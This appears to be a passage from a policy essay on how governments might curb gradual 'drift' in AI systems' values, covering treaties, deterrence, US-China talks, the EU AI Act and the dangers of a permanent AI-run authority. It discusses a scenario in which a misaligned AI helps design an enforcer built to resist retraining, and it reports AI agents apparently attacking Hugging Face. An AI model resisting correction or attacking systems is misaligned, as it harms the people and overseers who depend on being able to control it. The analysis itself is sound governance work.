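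A limit on chips wouldn't stop selection either. If a treaty fixed the world's supply, systems that give nothing to people could still outbid those that give something, and so gain a growing share of the chips. The treaty would slow drift indirectly, because developers would build fewer successors and values would have fewer chances to change.

### Who would enforce the rules

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They argue that states can sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner control of the world, by hacking it or, if that fails, attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage should then deter everyone from attempting such a project.

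Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate globally.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a third system, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Consensus-1 is designed to keep enforcing the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it.

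| Proposal | What it would watch | Who would enforce it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Chips, large training runs and certain research | A council led by the United States and China, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Small-scale retraining, memories, and competition among existing systems |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival projects that could lead to dominance | Each state, by sabotage | Slow changes that no state sees as a threat |
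| Amodei's three steps | Models at the leading companies | The companies at first, and governments if they agree | Open-weight models, and much of what happens after release |
| Consensus-1 | Whatever the treaty covers | An AI that nobody can retrain | Mistakes in the treaty or in its own values |

Deterrence could prolong drift. If it works, no state gains control of the world, so AI systems in different countries keep competing. Hendrycks himself expected this kind of competition to favour selfish systems.

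The draft treaty covers only a small part of the drift problem. Its technical body could test models from supervised training runs, and Scher and colleagues expect that this might include tests for unexpected behaviour. They accept that nobody can stop people from using powerful open-weight models already made public, but they would ban using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an existing model. They also list regulating interactions between AI agents among the things governments could do now, but give no details.

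Of the four, Amodei's evaluators would be best placed to study transmission, because they could compare each new version of a model, including unreleased versions, with the original. They would see much less of selection, which depends on which models customers choose and what competitors do.

Consensus-1 could in principle watch everything and act at once. But in that ending, one of the two systems that design it is misaligned, and its protection against retraining would make any mistake in the design hard to correct.

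### What governments had agreed by late 2026

American and Chinese officials had candid and constructive exchanges about AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

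The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting between the two leaders in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

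Tests before release can show which values a system starts with, but not how those values change afterwards. The alert channel would help mainly with sudden harm, because a slow fall in average giving would produce no incident to report. It also can't work faster than developers find out what their own systems have done. After the July attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers.

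The dialogue resembles the early stages of a path that Scher and colleagues describe, in which rivals first set up secure channels and share information, then notify each other before large training runs, and only later accept limits. If the two governments follow that path, they could add repeated tests of deployed systems well before they are ready to limit training.

In the United States, the Trump administration and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. An auditor could look for drift in a company's models, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

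The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the act's requirements. Developers who follow it have to keep monitoring models after release and consider whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Of the existing arrangements, this comes closest to addressing both change over time and interaction between systems. But it assesses each developer's models separately, so every developer could comply while the most careful ones lost customers to the rest.

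The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House notes that the UN generally can't override governments on technology, and that consensus tends to produce weak texts. The panel could still help with drift by publishing regular estimates of how deployed systems were changing, which wouldn't require any power over governments.

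### Why binding agreement is blocked

Before the September talks, Chatham House thought binding coordination looked "difficult, if not impossible" under the conditions of the time. The United States had no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China couldn't accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Many poorer countries wanted access to AI more than strict rules, because they depended on American or Chinese technology.

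Governments also have far less money and knowledge than the companies they would regulate. Chatham House notes that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest more than $500 billion in 2026, according to industry estimates. Regulators often have to rely on what developers choose to tell them. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts and whose evidence to trust, which makes it hard for them to agree on whether anyone has broken a rule.

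Chatham House expects that a lasting system may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become politically harder than coordinating. This is discouraging for governing drift, because gradual change may never cause a crisis. It could also weaken people's influence so much that they can't respond well if one comes. And if a crisis leads to a treaty, governments will probably write it to prevent a repeat of that crisis.

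Governments may also leave out of a treaty whatever they can't verify. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. An AI treaty could similarly limit data centres without covering the values of AI systems.

There are good reasons to think the deadlock could end, however. China's objection applies to inspectors who read models, but much less to inspectors who count chips or measure electricity use. Countries that deeply mistrust each other can also agree to intrusive checks. The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, even though the countries involved had spent decades preparing for nuclear war with each other.

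Political leaders may also have selfish reasons to want stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI systems think much faster than people and speed up technology, wars and shifts of power that once took centuries could happen within a single lifetime. A leader who wanted only to stay safe and in office until old age might then support much stronger institutions. Rivals might also trust a treaty more if a jointly designed AI like Consensus-1 enforced it, provided both could check the design.

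Drift is slow, which makes agreement easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. A single holdout is enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence, whereas a holdout that merely neglects people has to outgrow everyone else before it can defeat an agreement on drift. The United States and China also have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could cover most systems from the start and add other countries over several years.

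### How an authority could become permanent

A world authority strong enough to stop drift could also do great harm if its purpose was wrong or changed for the worse. The long-lived AI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be that strong if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

They expect a world authority to last partly because the usual causes of collapse would disappear. Foreign enemies have destroyed many regimes, including Nazi Germany after 12 years, but a world authority would have none. New technologies have often helped one group overtake another, but a small advantage wouldn't be enough to overtake an institution that already has nearly all the power. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems in those jobs wouldn't do.

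The institution could afford to watch everyone if computing became much cheaper. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, having one AI watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person a year, or $700 trillion for 8 billion people, which is several times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the total would be about $7 trillion, or roughly 6% of present world output. In the past, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only have to stop people from building very destructive weapons, raising a rival military force or leaving for space without permission.

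An institution could become permanent without anyone choosing permanence at the start. It might first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to make itself stable for centuries as it grew more certain of its values. There might be no single day when people could see that they were about to lose the power to change it.

An authority whose job was to prevent drift might treat the abolition of a cruel practice as a failure, since people's values would have changed. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could preserve even values that would turn out to be incoherent by preventing people from thinking carefully about them. A tyrant could use the same methods to keep power.

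However, not building a stable institution doesn't guarantee that the future stays open. If there is a constant chance each year that someone locks in bad values, it will probably happen eventually. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 63% over 1,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think some stability may be necessary to protect people's ability to change their minds. They suggest that an institution might resist every cause of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

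### How institutions drift or fall into the wrong hands

Most international bodies are far too weak to last a million years. They also have more ordinary problems: their members lose interest, their staff come to depend on the companies they inspect, or a powerful government uses the body for its own purposes.

The draft treaty illustrates the last danger. Its executive council begins with two members, the United States and China, who can amend the treaty if they both agree. Other countries can only make recommendations. The council also reviews whether an attack on another country's data centre was justified, so the United States or China would help to judge any attack it carried out itself. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse, because a private race to superintelligence could leave between one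 and ten people in control of it.

This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon and considers it that dangerous. It is less convincing as a defence of a powerful authority to govern drift, because the harm from slow drift is less certain and comes later, while the authority would have its powers immediately.

Selection can also operate inside an authority. If its departments receive more money when they report more violations, those that interpret the rules most broadly will grow fastest, even if no official becomes stricter. The same process the authority was supposed to prevent could then lead it to limit far more than its founders intended.

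AI inspectors could reduce bribery and favouritism, but they might share the blind spots of the systems they inspect. They would also leave fewer people in a position to refuse an unjust order.

### How to limit the authority

People could give the authority a narrow mandate. The draft treaty limits attacks to those that prevent superintelligence, forbids using them to take territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to state publicly what would end them. A mandate over chips is easier to stay within than one over values, because inspectors can count chips, while almost any behaviour could be a sign of bad values. An authority over drift might therefore deal only with a few kinds of conduct, such as evading shutdown or concealing a retrained version.

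Expiry dates on the authority's powers would help if somebody captured it anyway. If the chance of capture is 1% each year and the powers never expire, the chance that a captured authority holds them after 100 years is about 63%. If the powers instead lapse every 20 years unless governments renew them, and a sound authority has a 50% chance of replacing a captured one each time, the chance falls to about 30%. But people who have captured an authority would probably try to remove the expiry date, so governments would need to keep enough power of their own to let it lapse.

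The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would never expire, and any country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters. This makes sense if one uncontrolled project could cause human extinction. Drift would do less damage during a short lapse in the rules. In the 100-system example, ten periods without rules would reduce the givers' share of output from 50% to about 46%, which leaves time to write better rules. Expiry dates are therefore a more practical safeguard for an authority that governs drift than for one that must prevent superintelligence.

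Governments could also divide the authority's powers, so that the people who measure drift don't decide on penalties. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own checks as well as using the shared technical body, so neither would have to rely on a single set of inspectors. But divided powers can lead to deadlock. Since both founding members must agree to any amendment, either can block changes that would repair the treaty as well as changes that would weaken it.

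Some rules could restrain competition without prescribing values or requiring an inspector to decide which systems are good. In the 100-system example, suppose the authority caps every system's growth at 18% per period. Givers and non-givers then grow equally fast, so selection stops, and average giving stays at 5% of output instead of falling to 1.6% after 100 periods. If the authority sets the cap too high, at 19%, average giving falls to 3%.

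Without such a limit, total output after 100 periods would be about 3.2 times as large. People would receive the same amount either way, since the givers would still grow at 18%, but with the limit that amount would be a larger share of the economy. The limit would also hold back a system that grew quickly because it cured diseases, and it would have to cover foreign competitors, or they would overtake everyone who complied.

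A growth limit does not address values that change in retraining, so the authority could also require each developer to publish the values its system is supposed to have, test every new version against them, and keep the original system so that people can restore it. The developer could still choose and revise those values, but it would have to announce any revision before releasing the changed system.
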